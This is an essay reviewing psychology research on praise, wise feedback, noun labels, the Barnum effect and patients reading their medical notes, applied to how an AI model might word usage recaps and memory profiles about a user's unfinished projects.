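The largest independent test gave the theory little support. Li and Bates (2019), in *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, ran three studies with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13. In the first, which closely followed Mueller and Dweck's procedure, the type of praise affected scores after failure, but the effect was barely statistically significant, and the measures of motivation didn't show the expected pattern.

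The other two studies added a comparison in which some children heard the sentence in the paper's title, a statement that ability is fixed and that effort gets hard things done. Praise for effort should do better than this sentence if it works by making children believe they can become smarter, and about equally well if it works just by mentioning effort. In these studies, praise for effort had no reliable benefit. Scientific American reported in *Debate Arises over Teaching "Growth Mindsets" to Motivate Students* that the paper found "little or no support" for the idea that believing ability can grow helps children cope with failure.

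Defenders had two main replies. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset debunked not so much* (2020) points to differences between the two sets of studies and argues that the original results were robust. The other reply is that Chinese children may respond to praise differently. That could be true, but it fits poorly with Dweck's earlier article for ASCD, *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, which reports the same result in inner-city and rural schools and among students of different ethnicities. An effect this consistent within one country could still disappear in another, but its defenders would need to explain why.

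Evidence on adults is more relevant to an assistant than evidence on fifth graders, but there is little of it. *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback* describes a 2011 experiment with college students. Students praised for their process reported more interest in the task than students praised as people, but they were no more likely to do things like take extra puzzles home. A developer who only asked users whether a recap motivated them could easily be misled about whether it changed their behavior.

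So the case against calling a user a "fearless explorer" shouldn't depend much on the claim that praising a person's character makes them give up later. The more reliable objection is that the project logs don't support the label. Separate experiments address how trait labels and nouns affect readers.

### Criticism that comes with a reason

Teachers and managers often try to soften criticism by praising something first. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) tested a different approach, known as wise feedback, in which the critic explains why they are being critical. The participants were seventh graders at a suburban public school in the northeastern United States. Half were Black and half were White, and all their teachers in the study were White.

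Each student wrote an essay about a personal hero, and the teacher marked it with the usual corrections and encouragement. The researchers then attached one of two notes, which the teacher had handwritten in advance. The wise note said that the teacher was commenting out of "very high expectations" and knew that the student could meet them. The ordinary note said that the teacher was commenting "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". Teachers didn't know which student got which note, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. Students could hand in a revision within about a week.

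| Students who revised | Ordinary note | Wise note |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | 27% (3 of 11) | 64% (7 of 11) |
| White students | 64% (7 of 11) | 82% (9 of 11) |

After adjustments for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft, the rates for Black students were 17% and 71%, a significant difference (p = 0.045). The adjusted rates for White students were 62% and 87%, which did not differ significantly.

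The whole effect among Black students depends on only four children. An exact test on the unadjusted counts gives a p-value of about 0.20, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The study also can't show that the note helped Black students more than White students, because the difference between the two effects was far from significant.

A second study the following year makes the result more believable. It had 44 new students, and the teachers required a revision. Among those who handed one in, Black students with the wise note scored 11.9 out of 15 after adjustment, compared with 9.5 for those with the ordinary note. Graders who didn't know the students or their notes also gave higher scores to the Black students who had received the wise note. Across both groups, students with the wise note made about 5.5 of the teacher's suggested corrections,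 compared with 2.2 for those with the ordinary note.

Yeager and colleagues argue that a Black student who gets a page of corrections from a White teacher may wonder whether the teacher is biased, and that the note works by replacing this suspicion with another explanation. In both studies the benefit was largest among Black students who had started with little trust in their school, as we would expect if they are right. But splitting such small groups by trust leaves only a handful of students in each.

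In earlier laboratory experiments by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues, Black college students responded no better to criticism when general praise came first to soften it than they did to criticism alone. Invoking high standards without assuring students that they could meet them didn't improve motivation either. So opening with "You had a lot of good ideas this spring" may not make the news about the 16 open projects any easier to use.

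Few later studies have tested wise feedback, and their results conflict. A University of Texas at Austin research brief reports that Black students who received the note had fewer discipline incidents the next year and were more likely to enroll in college years later. That is a lot to expect from one note on one essay, so the result needs testing in a much larger trial. Troy, Moua and Van Boekel (2024) ran what they call the first conceptual replication, with 94 undergraduates, and didn't reproduce the earlier findings, possibly because college students need the reassurance less.

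*Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) describes an early effort to scale up wise feedback by teaching it to teachers in an online course. The largest trial so far started with 36 teachers. It measured their confidence in giving criticism, so it can't show whether their students learned more.

An assistant that writes "I have high expectations and I know you can finish this" probably also needs to give its grounds. Yeager and colleagues limited their studies to students with B and C averages, because a student with a D or an F might reasonably doubt that the teacher had grounds for high expectations. A user who has finished 4 of 20 projects could have the same doubt, and may also doubt that software expects anything of anyone. An assistant with access to the log could instead give grounds that the user can check: "One of the 4 you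 finished was about as big as this one."

### When the critic is an AI

Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students. They found no significant difference between AI and human feedback in students' learning (g = 0.25, where g is d with a correction for small samples) or in students' opinions of the feedback (g = −0.20).

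The confidence interval for learning runs from −0.11 to 0.60, which includes both a slight disadvantage for AI and a fairly large advantage, so the result doesn't prove that AI and human feedback are equal. The AI and the human also usually wrote different comments, so a difference could come from the comments themselves. To test whether the source matters, researchers have to give people the same kind of comments under different labels.

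Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, studied 148 adults who were learning to make pictures with code. Claude wrote all the feedback from a single template that mixed encouragement with specific corrections. Some participants knew that an AI had written it, but the researchers told others that it came from a human teaching assistant. Because a human would need time to read the code, participants in the teaching assistant group waited a minute for each set of comments. One of the two groups that knew about the AI waited just as long.

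Participants who believed they were dealing with a teaching assistant spent more time on the exercises than the AI group with the same wait (d = 0.61). The p-value was 0.013, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set in advance to account for testing several outcomes. But 23 of the 50 people in the teaching-assistant group didn't believe the assistant was real, and they spent less time and wrote simpler code than people who knew they were dealing with an AI.

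People were not assigned to be believers or doubters, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the gap, although they had looked alike on the measures taken beforehand. The two differences in time are also about the same size and in opposite directions, so the label may have made almost no difference to the average time across everyone who was told about a teaching assistant.

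The doubters' reaction is the more useful result for an assistant. A recap that opens with "we noticed" could suggest that employees had been reading the user's chats. Some users would find this creepy, and others wouldn't believe it. If users react as the doubters did, it would be safer to say plainly that a model wrote the recap.

Another label experiment found nearly the opposite effect on effort. In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, students thought less of the same feedback when it was labeled as AI-generated, yet they made significantly more changes to their text than students who thought it came from a teacher. The paper suggests they did so because they worried less about being judged. The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, since editing a text and spending time on a coding tutorial are different kinds of effort, but together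 they leave open whether an AI label makes people try harder.

Yang and Yamashita (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, gave 137 people harsh reviews of their writing. Some reviews came with a positive summary written by an AI, and the overall rating was either high or low. The summary made people more willing to accept the criticism, but the low rating led them to put more work into revising. A developer who tests only whether users accept a description might therefore choose a kind version over a blunt one that would lead to more effort. Testing only effort could also mislead the developer, because extra effort after a low rating might not last, and the experiment covered a single piece of writing.

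A more specific risk is that users will resent the criticism. In *Shame or Anger?*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) had participants read about an employee whom either a manager or an AI had criticized for falling short at work. The manager's criticism evoked more shame and the AI's more anger. The researchers argue that people see a manager's criticism as a judgment by someone whose opinion matters, while an AI's criticism seems rigid and made without knowledge of the circumstances, and there is nobody to argue with.

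In a later survey of employees at nine Chinese companies, shame after a manager's criticism was associated with taking on more responsibility and looking for resources, while anger after an AI's criticism was associated with avoiding difficult tasks. A survey can't show that the anger caused the avoidance. In the scenarios, the manager's feedback was also more personal than the AI's, so the style of the criticism may explain part of the difference. Still, a user whose projects stalled because of an illness the assistant didn't know about would have good reason to be angry at a bare count of stalled projects.

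Turel (2025) found that people selectively forget negative feedback from an AI, as they do with criticism from other people, and that hurt self-esteem and anger help explain why. If this holds, a user may remember the praise in a balanced recap better than the criticism. Turel still concludes that an AI is likely to do at least as well as a human source of feedback.

### From one essay to three months of projects

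Most of these experiments gave people feedback on a single task, from a person they knew or could picture, with a chance to do better soon afterward. A usage report usually covers many tasks and doesn't lead to another attempt at any of them, so it is probably riskier than the feedback in the experiments. If a report counts 20 projects, the only thing they all have in common is the user who started them, so the user may explain the total by their own character. According to Kluger and DeNisi's theory, feedback helps least when it directs people's attention to themselves.

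An assistant could avoid some of this by going back to a single task. "The invoicing tool is still missing its export function" gives the user something to do next, much as the teachers' corrections did. The research on feedback modestly supports this approach, although none of these experiments tested it on a report the recipient hadn't requested.

It's also unclear what would count as an improvement. A student who hands in an essay knows the teacher wants a better one, but the user with 20 projects may never have meant to finish them all. Suppose the user is so ashamed of the count that they start only 5 projects next quarter, and they finish 4. Their completion rate rises from 20% to 80%, but they have finished the same number of projects as before. Whether that is progress depends on what they would have learned from the other 15.

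Repetition could also matter. Yeager and colleagues attached one note to one essay, while a monthly recap arrives 12 times a year. Users might get used to the recap and stop caring, or seeing the same unwelcome number each month might slowly change how they see themselves. An experiment with a single round of feedback can't show which is more likely.

A company that already sends recaps could test much of this. It could ask users which open projects they still want to finish, then randomly assign each user to get a count of their open projects, a count with one suggested next step, or neither. A month later, it could check whether the projects they named had moved forward. It should also ask which ones they had decided to drop, since some of the 16 may not be worth finishing.

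## Experiments on labels and wording

A company that ran such a test would also have to decide how to word the count. "You left 16 projects unfinished" and "you are a quitter" could come from the same log but affect users differently. Psychologists study such effects by keeping the facts fixed and changing a word or two.

Some experiments on labels and wording measure what readers think of another person, while others measure what people think of themselves or what they do next. An assistant usually addresses the person it is describing, so the experiments on self-image and behavior are more relevant, but their results are less consistent.

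### Nouns and verbs

In *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, Gelman and Heyman (1999) told 115 five- and seven-year-olds about imaginary people such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children heard a noun ("She is a carrot-eater") and half heard a verb ("She eats carrots whenever she can"). Those who heard the noun expected the habit to be more stable over time and in different situations.

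"Whenever she can" already describes a strong habit, so the noun must have added something besides frequency. This suggests "you are a quitter" would sound more permanent than "you quit whenever you can".

Nouns may also affect how people see themselves. In an experiment by Gregory Walton and Mahzarin Banaji (2004), people rated their own tastes as stronger and more stable after writing sentences like "I am a Shakespeare-reader" than after writing sentences like "I read Shakespeare a lot". But the participants already had those tastes, and a user can reject a noun that an assistant picks. Both experiments measured only judgments, not what anyone did afterward.

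### Asking people to "be a voter"

Christopher Bryan and colleagues (2011) tested whether using a noun instead of a verb could change behavior. Shortly before an election, they gave people a ten-question online survey. One version asked, "How important is it to you to be a voter in the upcoming election?" The other asked how important it was "to vote". They then checked official records to see who had voted. Turnout among people asked about being a voter was 14 percentage points higher in California and 11 points higher in New Jersey.

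They proposed that the noun makes voting a chance to claim an identity people value. Bryan told National Geographic that the noun has to describe someone people want to be, and doubted that "energy saver" was desirable enough. A recap that calls users "finishers" might have no effect because that label may not be desirable enough either.

The reported effects are very large for a change of one or two words. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, point out that a piece of nonpartisan mail raises turnout by about half a percentage point on average, and a call from a volunteer by 2.9 points. The California experiment had only 88 people, so its 14-point effect amounts to about six extra voters. Gerber's team put the same questions to a much larger group by telephone and found no benefit from the noun. A later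 experiment, before the 2016 presidential election, also found no benefit.

| Election | People compared | Turnout with noun | Turnout with verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 presidential | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| New Jersey, 2009 governor | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% |
| Three states, 2014 primaries | 4,468 | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Seven states, 2016 presidential | 1,678 | 75.9% | 78.5% |

In the 2014 experiment, the noun changed people's survey answers. On 7 of the 10 questions, people asked about "being a voter" answered more positively than people asked about "voting", but the two groups voted at about the same rate. Gerber's team also estimated that both versions were less effective at raising turnout than a much shorter, ordinary message encouraging people to vote.

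Three of the original researchers replied that their theory didn't predict an effect in those primaries, because nearly half of the races were uncontested and being a voter doesn't mean much when there is nothing to decide. Gerber's team then repeated the experiment in four more prominent elections in 2015 and again reported no effect.

Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) reanalyzed the 2015 data in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*. They objected that Gerber's team had used a statistical model with 95 control variables, many of them closely correlated, which let a small number of participants distort the estimate. In the 270 other models they tried, the median estimate was that the noun raised turnout by 3.6 points.

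The criticism of the controls seems fair, because a real effect shouldn't depend on one unusual set of controls. But Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien chose which alternative models to count as reasonable, and they acknowledge that they aren't impartial. Their estimate of 3.6 points is only about a third of the smaller original effect.

Gerber, Huber and Fang (*Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, 2020) designed the 2016 experiment to answer the objections. They registered their analysis in advance, used an online survey as the original researchers had, and ran it the day before a presidential election. Their reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −6.5 to +1.3 points for the noun's effect, which excludes even a 3.6-point increase. In the three most competitive states the interval is wider, from about −5 to +6.5, so a modest effect in close races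 is still possible, but one of 11 to 14 points is very unlikely.

These failures don't show that "quitter" is harmless, because "quitter" differs from "you left projects unfinished" in more than grammar. *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026) reviews the voting dispute and distinguishes trivial cues from loaded words. In one of its examples, survey support for gay people serving in the US military was 10 points higher when the question used "gay" instead of "homosexual". People used "homosexual" as a pejorative more often at the time, so the difference isn't surprising. The respondents were giving opinions about other people, though, and opinions are easier to change than behavior.

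### Asking people not to "be a cheater"

Noun wording has held up better as a warning. *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater* (Bryan, Adams and Monin, 2013) reports three experiments in which people could lie for money without anyone finding out. In the first, 53 people on a university campus thought of a number from 1 to 10, and then learned that an even number would win them $5. Of the people told the study was about how common "cheating" is, 14 of 27 claimed an even number, compared with 6 of 26 when the experimenter had talked about "cheaters".

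In the third experiment, 99 Facebook users flipped a coin ten times at home and earned a dollar for each head they reported. Honest reports would average about 5 heads. People who had read "Please don't cheat" reported 6.22 on average, hardly fewer than the 6.31 reported by people who had read no warning. Those who had read "Please don't be a cheater" reported 5.23. The difference between the two warned groups was fairly large (d = 0.71).

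Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, repeated this experiment with 768 people in Japan, using a plan they had registered in advance. People reported an average of 5.22 heads with the verb, 5.33 with no warning and 4.86 with the noun. The noun again produced the fewest, but the difference between the warnings had shrunk to d = 0.22, about a third of a head per person. Guo and colleagues also cite a replication by Tamar Savir and Eyal Gamliel, with an overall effect of 0.17.

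The entry *When cheating would make you a cheater* in FORRT's replication database lists both attempts as successful. Both confirmed the direction of the effect, but a developer who planned around the original effect size would get a smaller effect than expected.

A recap also differs from these warnings because it comes after the behavior. The participants hadn't cheated yet and could avoid the label by being honest, but a user who reads "you are a quitter" has already left 16 projects unfinished. Bryan, Adams and Monin also worry that people who read the warning and cheat anyway might come to see themselves as cheaters and cheat more in future. The three experiments didn't test this.

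Research with children suggests that favorable nouns carry a similar risk. Guo and colleagues describe experiments in which more children helped when asked to "be a helper" than when asked to help. In later research, the noun could backfire after a setback, perhaps because a child who fails at helping starts to doubt that they are a helper.

### Labels that people live up to

A label might also work by giving people something to live up to. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, compared three fifth-grade classes. One class repeatedly heard that they were neat and tidy, another heard that they should be, and the third heard neither.

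According to Cass (2014), a summary of the experiment on a student blog, the researchers checked how many children threw a written assignment in the wastebasket when told to. Before the treatment, 15% of the class that would hear "you are tidy" did so, compared with 16% and 20% in the other two classes. After eight days, the "you are tidy" class had improved the most, and the improvement was still there two weeks later. By then, the class that had heard "you should be tidy" had fallen slightly below the class that had heard neither message.

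Each treatment had only one class, so a difference between the teachers or the groups of children could explain some of this. But a second study, of second graders learning math, had similar results. Children who repeatedly heard that they were good at math, or motivated to do well in it, improved more than children who heard that they should be. A group that simply received rewards for solving problems also did well.

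The math result is hard to reconcile with Mueller and Dweck's finding that children who were told they were smart did worse after a failure. Perhaps praise for ability helps until children fail, as they did on Mueller and Dweck's harder puzzles.

The label in the tidiness experiment was false when the children first heard it, since only 15% of the class used the wastebasket. The method still worked, which is awkward for anyone who thinks descriptions should be accurate. Miller, Brickman and Bolen suggest that it worked partly because it disguised the attempt to persuade, whereas "you should be tidy" implies that the child isn't.

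A developer could copy the method by having an assistant tell the user with 4 finished projects, "You're someone who finishes things." This might lead the user to finish more projects, but the assistant would be deceiving them to get that result, which is hard to defend. The user could also easily see from the project list that the statement is false.

*Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) tested labels based on something people had done. Some people who gave to a charity were told they were charitable, and some who refused were told they were uncharitable. When a second charity later asked for money, labeled donors gave more than other donors, and labeled refusers gave less than other refusers. One refusal is poor evidence of a person's character, but the label seems to have made the next refusal more likely. Similarly, an assistant that calls a user a quitter could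 make them more likely to abandon their next project.

Negative labels don't always work this way. *Social labeling and compliance* describes earlier experiments in which people given a negative label became less willing to agree to a later request, and others in which they became more willing. The paper suggests that the result depends on whether the request is related to the label. Some users might well finish a project to prove the assistant wrong, but an assistant can't reliably tell who they are, and it would have to insult other users to motivate those few.

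### Labels that change how professionals judge a person

The evidence is more direct when the reader is judging somebody else. In *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff (2010) gave mental health clinicians a short description of a man who was struggling in a court-ordered treatment program. The text was the same for everyone, except that half the clinicians read that he was "a substance abuser" and half read that he had "a substance use disorder". Those who read "substance abuser" agreed more strongly that he was to blame and that punishment was appropriate.

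Since only the term changed, the experiment is good evidence that a label can increase blame, even among clinicians, whose training should make them resistant to this effect. But they were answering a questionnaire about a fictional man, and might have reacted less to the term after talking to a real patient for an hour.

In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Anna Goddu and colleagues had medical students and residents read a chart note about a hypothetical patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes episodes of severe pain. One version of the note was neutral, and the other used judgmental language about the patient and his need for opioids. Readers of the judgmental note had a worse opinion of the patient and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain.

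The two notes differed in many phrases, and some of the differences suggested facts about the patient's life. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of any single word than Kelly and Westerhoff's. But it is closer to how an assistant writes a memory profile, making dozens of small wording choices, none of which looks serious by itself.

In both experiments, readers knew nothing about the person except what was on the page. A manager who opens an employee's usage report is in the same position, as is a doctor who receives a summary written by a patient's assistant. If the summary contains "gives up on things", the doctor may expect the patient to give up on treatment too. For these readers, a developer has good reason to prefer "finished 4 of 20 projects", with a note on how many were recent. How people react to notes about themselves is a separate question.

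### When people want the label

Diagnostic terms can also help people, so the stigma experiments don't show that assistants should avoid all of them. Someone who has spent years believing they are lazy may find "ADHD" a much kinder explanation. A diagnosis can also lead to treatment, help at work or school, and contact with people who have the same difficulties. Rebecca Sims and colleagues (2021), in *Consequences of a Diagnostic Label*, reviewed studies of many conditions and found that people described benefits such as relief and harms such as distress.

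An assistant's guess can't provide all of these benefits. An employer won't adjust someone's workload because an assistant saw signs of ADHD in their project log. The guess might persuade the user to see a clinician, which could be very valuable, or it might give them a wrong explanation that they stop questioning. If the user asks why they leave projects unfinished, the assistant can mention ADHD as one possibility among several and explain how a clinician would assess it. This offers most of the same help without telling the user that they have a condition.

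People also disagree about how to word a diagnosis they already have. Person-first language puts the person before the condition, as in "person with autism", so that the condition doesn't seem to define them. This fits the research in which a noun made a habit look more lasting. But many autistic and Deaf people prefer identity-first language, such as "autistic person" or "Deaf person". They see autism or deafness as part of who they are, and may feel that separating it from the person implies it is shameful.

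In *Which terms should be used to describe autism?*, Lorcan Kenny and colleagues (2016) surveyed the autism community in the United Kingdom. Autistic adults tended to favor "autistic", professionals were more likely to favor "person with autism", and no term suited everyone. Preferences also vary between countries. Riley Buijsman and colleagues (2022) found that most of the autistic adults they surveyed in the Netherlands preferred person-first language.

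So an assistant shouldn't apply one rule to everybody with the same diagnosis. It can usually do better by using the user's own term, which often appears in earlier chats. This works for identities but not for insults that users direct at themselves. A user who writes "I'm such a quitter" after a bad day hasn't chosen "quitter" as an identity, and an assistant that repeats the word a month later would make a passing complaint look like an established fact.

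Replacing a stigmatizing term may also help only for a while. "Moron" and "imbecile" were once clinical terms. Clinicians later replaced them with "mental retardation", and when that also became an insult, they switched to "intellectual disability". The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this the euphemism treadmill. He argues that the new word picks up the old associations because people's attitudes to the thing it names haven't changed.

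The same could happen inside a product. If every recap calls unfinished projects "explorations", users will soon learn that the word means "unfinished", and "you had 16 explorations" may start to sound sarcastic. A developer would therefore need to keep updating any list of kind words. Plain counts should last longer because they depend less on a word's associations.

### Which effects to expect

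The experiments differ in whose opinion or behavior they measured, and this matters as much as how well the results have held up.

| Change in wording | What the researchers measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Substance abuser", or a judgmental chart note | Professionals' opinions of a patient, and planned pain treatment | Well supported for opinions of a stranger, though the patients were fictional |
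| "Carrot-eater" instead of "eats carrots" | How lasting a habit seems | Supported, mainly for judgments about others |
| "Don't be a cheater" instead of "don't cheat" | People's own honesty | Replicated, but with a small effect |
| "You are tidy" or "you are uncharitable" | People's own later behavior | Old experiments, with mixed results for negative labels |
| "Be a voter" instead of "vote" | Whether people voted | Contested, with no effect in the preregistered test |

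A developer can therefore be fairly confident that calling a user a "quitter" will make other readers think worse of the user, and that the word will sound more permanent than a sentence about unfinished projects. There is much less reason to believe that calling someone a "quitter" or a "finisher" will make them one.

The two kinds of result may differ because some readers already know more than others. A clinician who reads "substance abuser" has only a paragraph about the person, while the user remembers the 20 projects and why most of them stopped. One word should therefore change the user's opinion less, though it may still hurt the user more than anyone else.

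## Studies of people reading descriptions of themselves

People know more about themselves than anyone else does, but they can still accept a description from someone who knows nothing about them. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) showed this with a class of psychology students.

### The Barnum effect

Forer had 39 students fill out a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and promised each a short personality sketch. A week later, he gave them all the same typed sketch, each copy with the student's name on it. Its 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," came mostly from a newsstand astrology book.

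The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The average was about 4.3, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had a similar one in their sketch. All the students raised their hands and burst out laughing.

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to rate vague, mostly favorable descriptions as accurate descriptions of themselves. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the research that followed Forer's. Besides being vague and flattering, typical Barnum descriptions include statements that are true of most people in the reader's group, and statements that cover both possibilities, such as that the reader is outgoing at some times and reserved at others.

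Dickson and Kelly don't think people who accept these statements are gullible, because many of the statements are true of them. The students mistakenly treated the truth of the sketch as evidence that the questionnaire worked. One student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. A user could likewise decide that an assistant understands them because of a few good lines in a recap.

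Forer's students would have rated "You explore widely before you settle" as accurate, since it fits anyone who has tried several things and kept one. One of Forer's own statements was that the reader has "a great deal of unused capacity", and a user with 16 open projects might think it was written for them. "You started 20 projects and finished 4" wouldn't work as a Barnum statement, because it is false for nearly everyone else.

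### What a user's approval is worth

Suppose a developer thinks a recap is equally likely to be specific to a user or to fit almost anyone. Suppose also that 95% of users would approve of a specific recap. About 87% of Forer's students approved of a generic sketch, so if users are like those students, a user's approval raises the probability that the recap is specific from 50% to only about 52%:

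0.95 / (0.95 + 0.87) ≈ 0.52

A user's disapproval is more informative than approval, because it lowers the probability to about 28%. The 95% figure is invented, but approval is weak evidence whenever people like generic descriptions nearly as much as specific ones.

Approval also depends on things other than accuracy. In most of the experiments that Dickson and Kelly reviewed, people rated a sketch as more accurate when they thought it was written specifically for them, and they accepted favorable sketches more readily than unfavorable ones. Most recaps are personal and favorable. Whether a computer or a person had scored the test made no significant difference, though those computers couldn't hold a conversation. People were more willing to accept unfavorable descriptions from a high-status source, so a user who is impressed by an assistant might be more likely to accept a description like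 "you are a quitter" from it.

Asking people "Could this be about someone else?" gets more useful answers than asking "Is this accurate?", since they may not consider the first question unless someone asks. In one experiment, students rated a Barnum sketch as accurate but, when asked directly, said it didn't describe them as unique individuals. In another, students rated a Barnum sketch as more accurate than their real test results, but less specific to them. A developer choosing between those two descriptions by these accuracy ratings alone would have chosen the generic one.

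Asking people later how they rated a description is less reliable than asking them at the time. Three weeks after the experiment, Forer asked the students to recall how they had rated the sketch. Of the 16 students present who had given it a 5, half remembered a lower rating. By then they knew about the trick, and Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem.

Dickson and Kelly also warn that praise from clients can reward clinicians for writing vague descriptions. Users' ratings could reward a model for the same thing.

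### Hearing test results from a psychologist

Researchers can also judge a description by how people feel weeks after hearing it. In *Therapeutic Effects of Providing MMPI-2 Test Feedback to College Students Awaiting Therapy*, Finn and Tonsager (1992) studied 60 students on the waiting list of a university counseling center. They randomly assigned 32 to take the MMPI-2, a 567-item questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and psychological problems, and to discuss the results with an examiner two weeks later. The other 28 also met the examiner twice, but talked about their current concerns and got no test results.

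The examiner began by asking students in the feedback group what they wanted to learn from the test. At the second meeting, she explained their scores and asked them to help decide which findings were valid. Two weeks later, the feedback group reported significantly less distress than the other group, and their distress had fallen by nearly one standard deviation since the start. Their self-esteem was higher both immediately after the meeting and two weeks later. Both groups felt equally liked by the examiner, so her warmth alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

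Much of what these students heard was unflattering, and 29 of the 32 had at least one score in the range that clinicians consider significant. Finn and Tonsager suggest the meetings helped because they confirmed what students already believed about themselves, as self-verification theory would predict, and did so sympathetically. The examiner could also offer a better explanation for something students disliked about themselves. One student thought she was lazy because she had trouble getting up in the morning, and the examiner told her that her trouble getting up was a sign of depression.

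The examiner had interviewed this student and given her an established test, and a supervisor closely oversaw the interpretation. An assistant that says "This looks like ADHD" has no such interview, test or supervision to support its interpretation.

Finn later recommended presenting findings in a particular order. Lilienfeld, Garb and Wood (2011), in *Unresolved Questions Concerning the Effectiveness of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention*, describe it as starting with interpretations that fit the client's self-image and moving on to those that challenge it. Ideas that are new to the client but don't contradict their self-image would naturally go in between. For a user who has told the assistant that they get bored easily but blames the unfinished projects on a lack of time, the order might be:

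1. "You've mentioned getting bored easily, and 16 of your 20 projects are still open."
2. "The 4 you finished were the 4 with a deadline."
3. "You stopped work on most of the others in the same week that you started something new."

The last statement conflicts with the user's explanation, but by then the user has seen that the assistant listened to them. They can also object at any point, as Finn and Tonsager's students could. A recap that shows all three statements on one screen keeps their order but removes the back-and-forth between the user and the assistant.

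This order can also be misused. Dickson and Kelly note that one or two strikingly accurate statements may lead people to accept everything that follows, which helps fortune-tellers. An assistant should therefore have separate evidence for each statement rather than rely on trust earned by the first.

Finn and Tonsager's experiment can't show whether the order matters, because it didn't compare different orders. It also had only one examiner, Tonsager. The feedback group was offered free testing, while the comparison group was told that their participation would help future students, so the feedback group had more reason to expect a benefit.

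### The dispute over therapeutic assessment

Poston and Hanson (2010), in *Meta-Analysis of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention*, pooled 17 studies of psychological testing with feedback (1,496 participants) and found an average effect of d = 0.42.

That is almost exactly the average that Kluger and DeNisi found for feedback on performance, but more than a third of their effects were negative, compared with only 1 of the 18 in this meta-analysis. Discussing results with people may be a safer way to give feedback, or the meta-analysis may have missed some of the failures.

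Some of the studies compared feedback with no feedback, while others compared a discussion with a written report. They measured outcomes ranging from drinking to confidence about choosing a career. The largest effect, d = 1.12, was for how well the sessions went, and it came from two studies with a total of 68 people.

Lilienfeld and colleagues objected that at least three of the studies had combined assessment with other kinds of therapy, which could have caused the improvement. They also counted 17 nonsignificant results, from 5 of the 17 articles, that Poston and Hanson had left out without explanation.

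These problems probably don't account for the whole effect. The 15 omitted results (of 17) for which Lilienfeld and colleagues give an effect size average about 0.29, which is below 0.42 but well above zero. Adding back all 17 lowers the overall average to roughly 0.38, with each study weighted by its number of participants and the two unknown results counted as zero. Also dropping the three mixed studies lowers it to about 0.36. Poston and Hanson defended their conclusion in a reply published the same year, and the figures mostly support them on these two points.

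Poston and Hanson excluded dissertations, so including unpublished studies could lower the average further. In a dissertation on a similar test, *The therapeutic effects of Millon Clinical Multiaxial Inventory -III assessment feedback*, Allen reported that feedback improved rapport and self-discovery but had no significant effect on self-esteem or symptoms.

The Barnum effect is a harder objection to answer. Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that none of the 17 studies ruled out that a generic description would have helped just as much. People may feel better because someone has explained their problems to them, even if the explanation is wrong.

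In 1979, Keith Halperin and C. R. Snyder assigned 48 women with a snake phobia to standard treatment, the same treatment plus a Barnum sketch (a personality description general enough to fit almost anyone), or no treatment. The women who received the sketch thought it was based on a questionnaire they had filled out. They improved more than the women who had only the treatment. On a test of how they behaved around a snake, the difference was d = 0.55, slightly larger than the average effect Poston and Hanson found for real results.

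But the sketch was unusually encouraging. It told the women that they had inner resources for learning to adapt, so it may have worked by making them expect the treatment to succeed. Lilienfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that people usually do better than chance at telling real test results from Barnum statements, which suggests that real results contain something that Barnum statements lack.

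Another trial they describe tested whether accurate information helps when only the therapist has it, by randomly assigning 134 patients to therapists who could or couldn't see their MMPI-2 results. Patients did no better when the therapist could see the results, so the benefit in Finn and Tonsager's experiment may have come mostly from the conversation. The trial also suggests that giving an assistant a memory profile of a user won't necessarily make it more helpful.

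The dispute means that developers can't assume a recap is accurate just because users feel better after reading it. "You are a fearless explorer" might cheer up a user as much as a careful account of the 20 projects, but it wouldn't remind them about the waiting client.

### Patients reading their doctors' notes

Patients who read their medical notes online are more like someone reading a recap, because they often have nobody there to explain the wording. *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* explains that US rules have required online access to these notes since April 2021, with few exceptions. Doctors traditionally wrote them for themselves and other professionals, to record their reasoning or justify a bill. Memory profiles have the same problem, since they are written for a model but users can read them.

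In 2021, Leonor Fernández and colleagues published a survey of nearly 23,000 patients at three US health systems. About 10.5% had felt judged or offended by something in their medical notes. OpenNotes, which promotes patients' access to their notes, summarizes the causes as errors, surprises, labeling and signs of disrespect. It adds that wording may matter most to patients in poor health.

Simola, Kujala and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Patient-Reported Offenses in Electronic Health Records*, found a similar overall rate in Finland, where 13.4% of respondents had felt offended. People who had recently received mental health care were more than twice as likely to have felt offended as most other patients.

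| Care in the past two years | Had felt offended |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.4% (166 of 654) |
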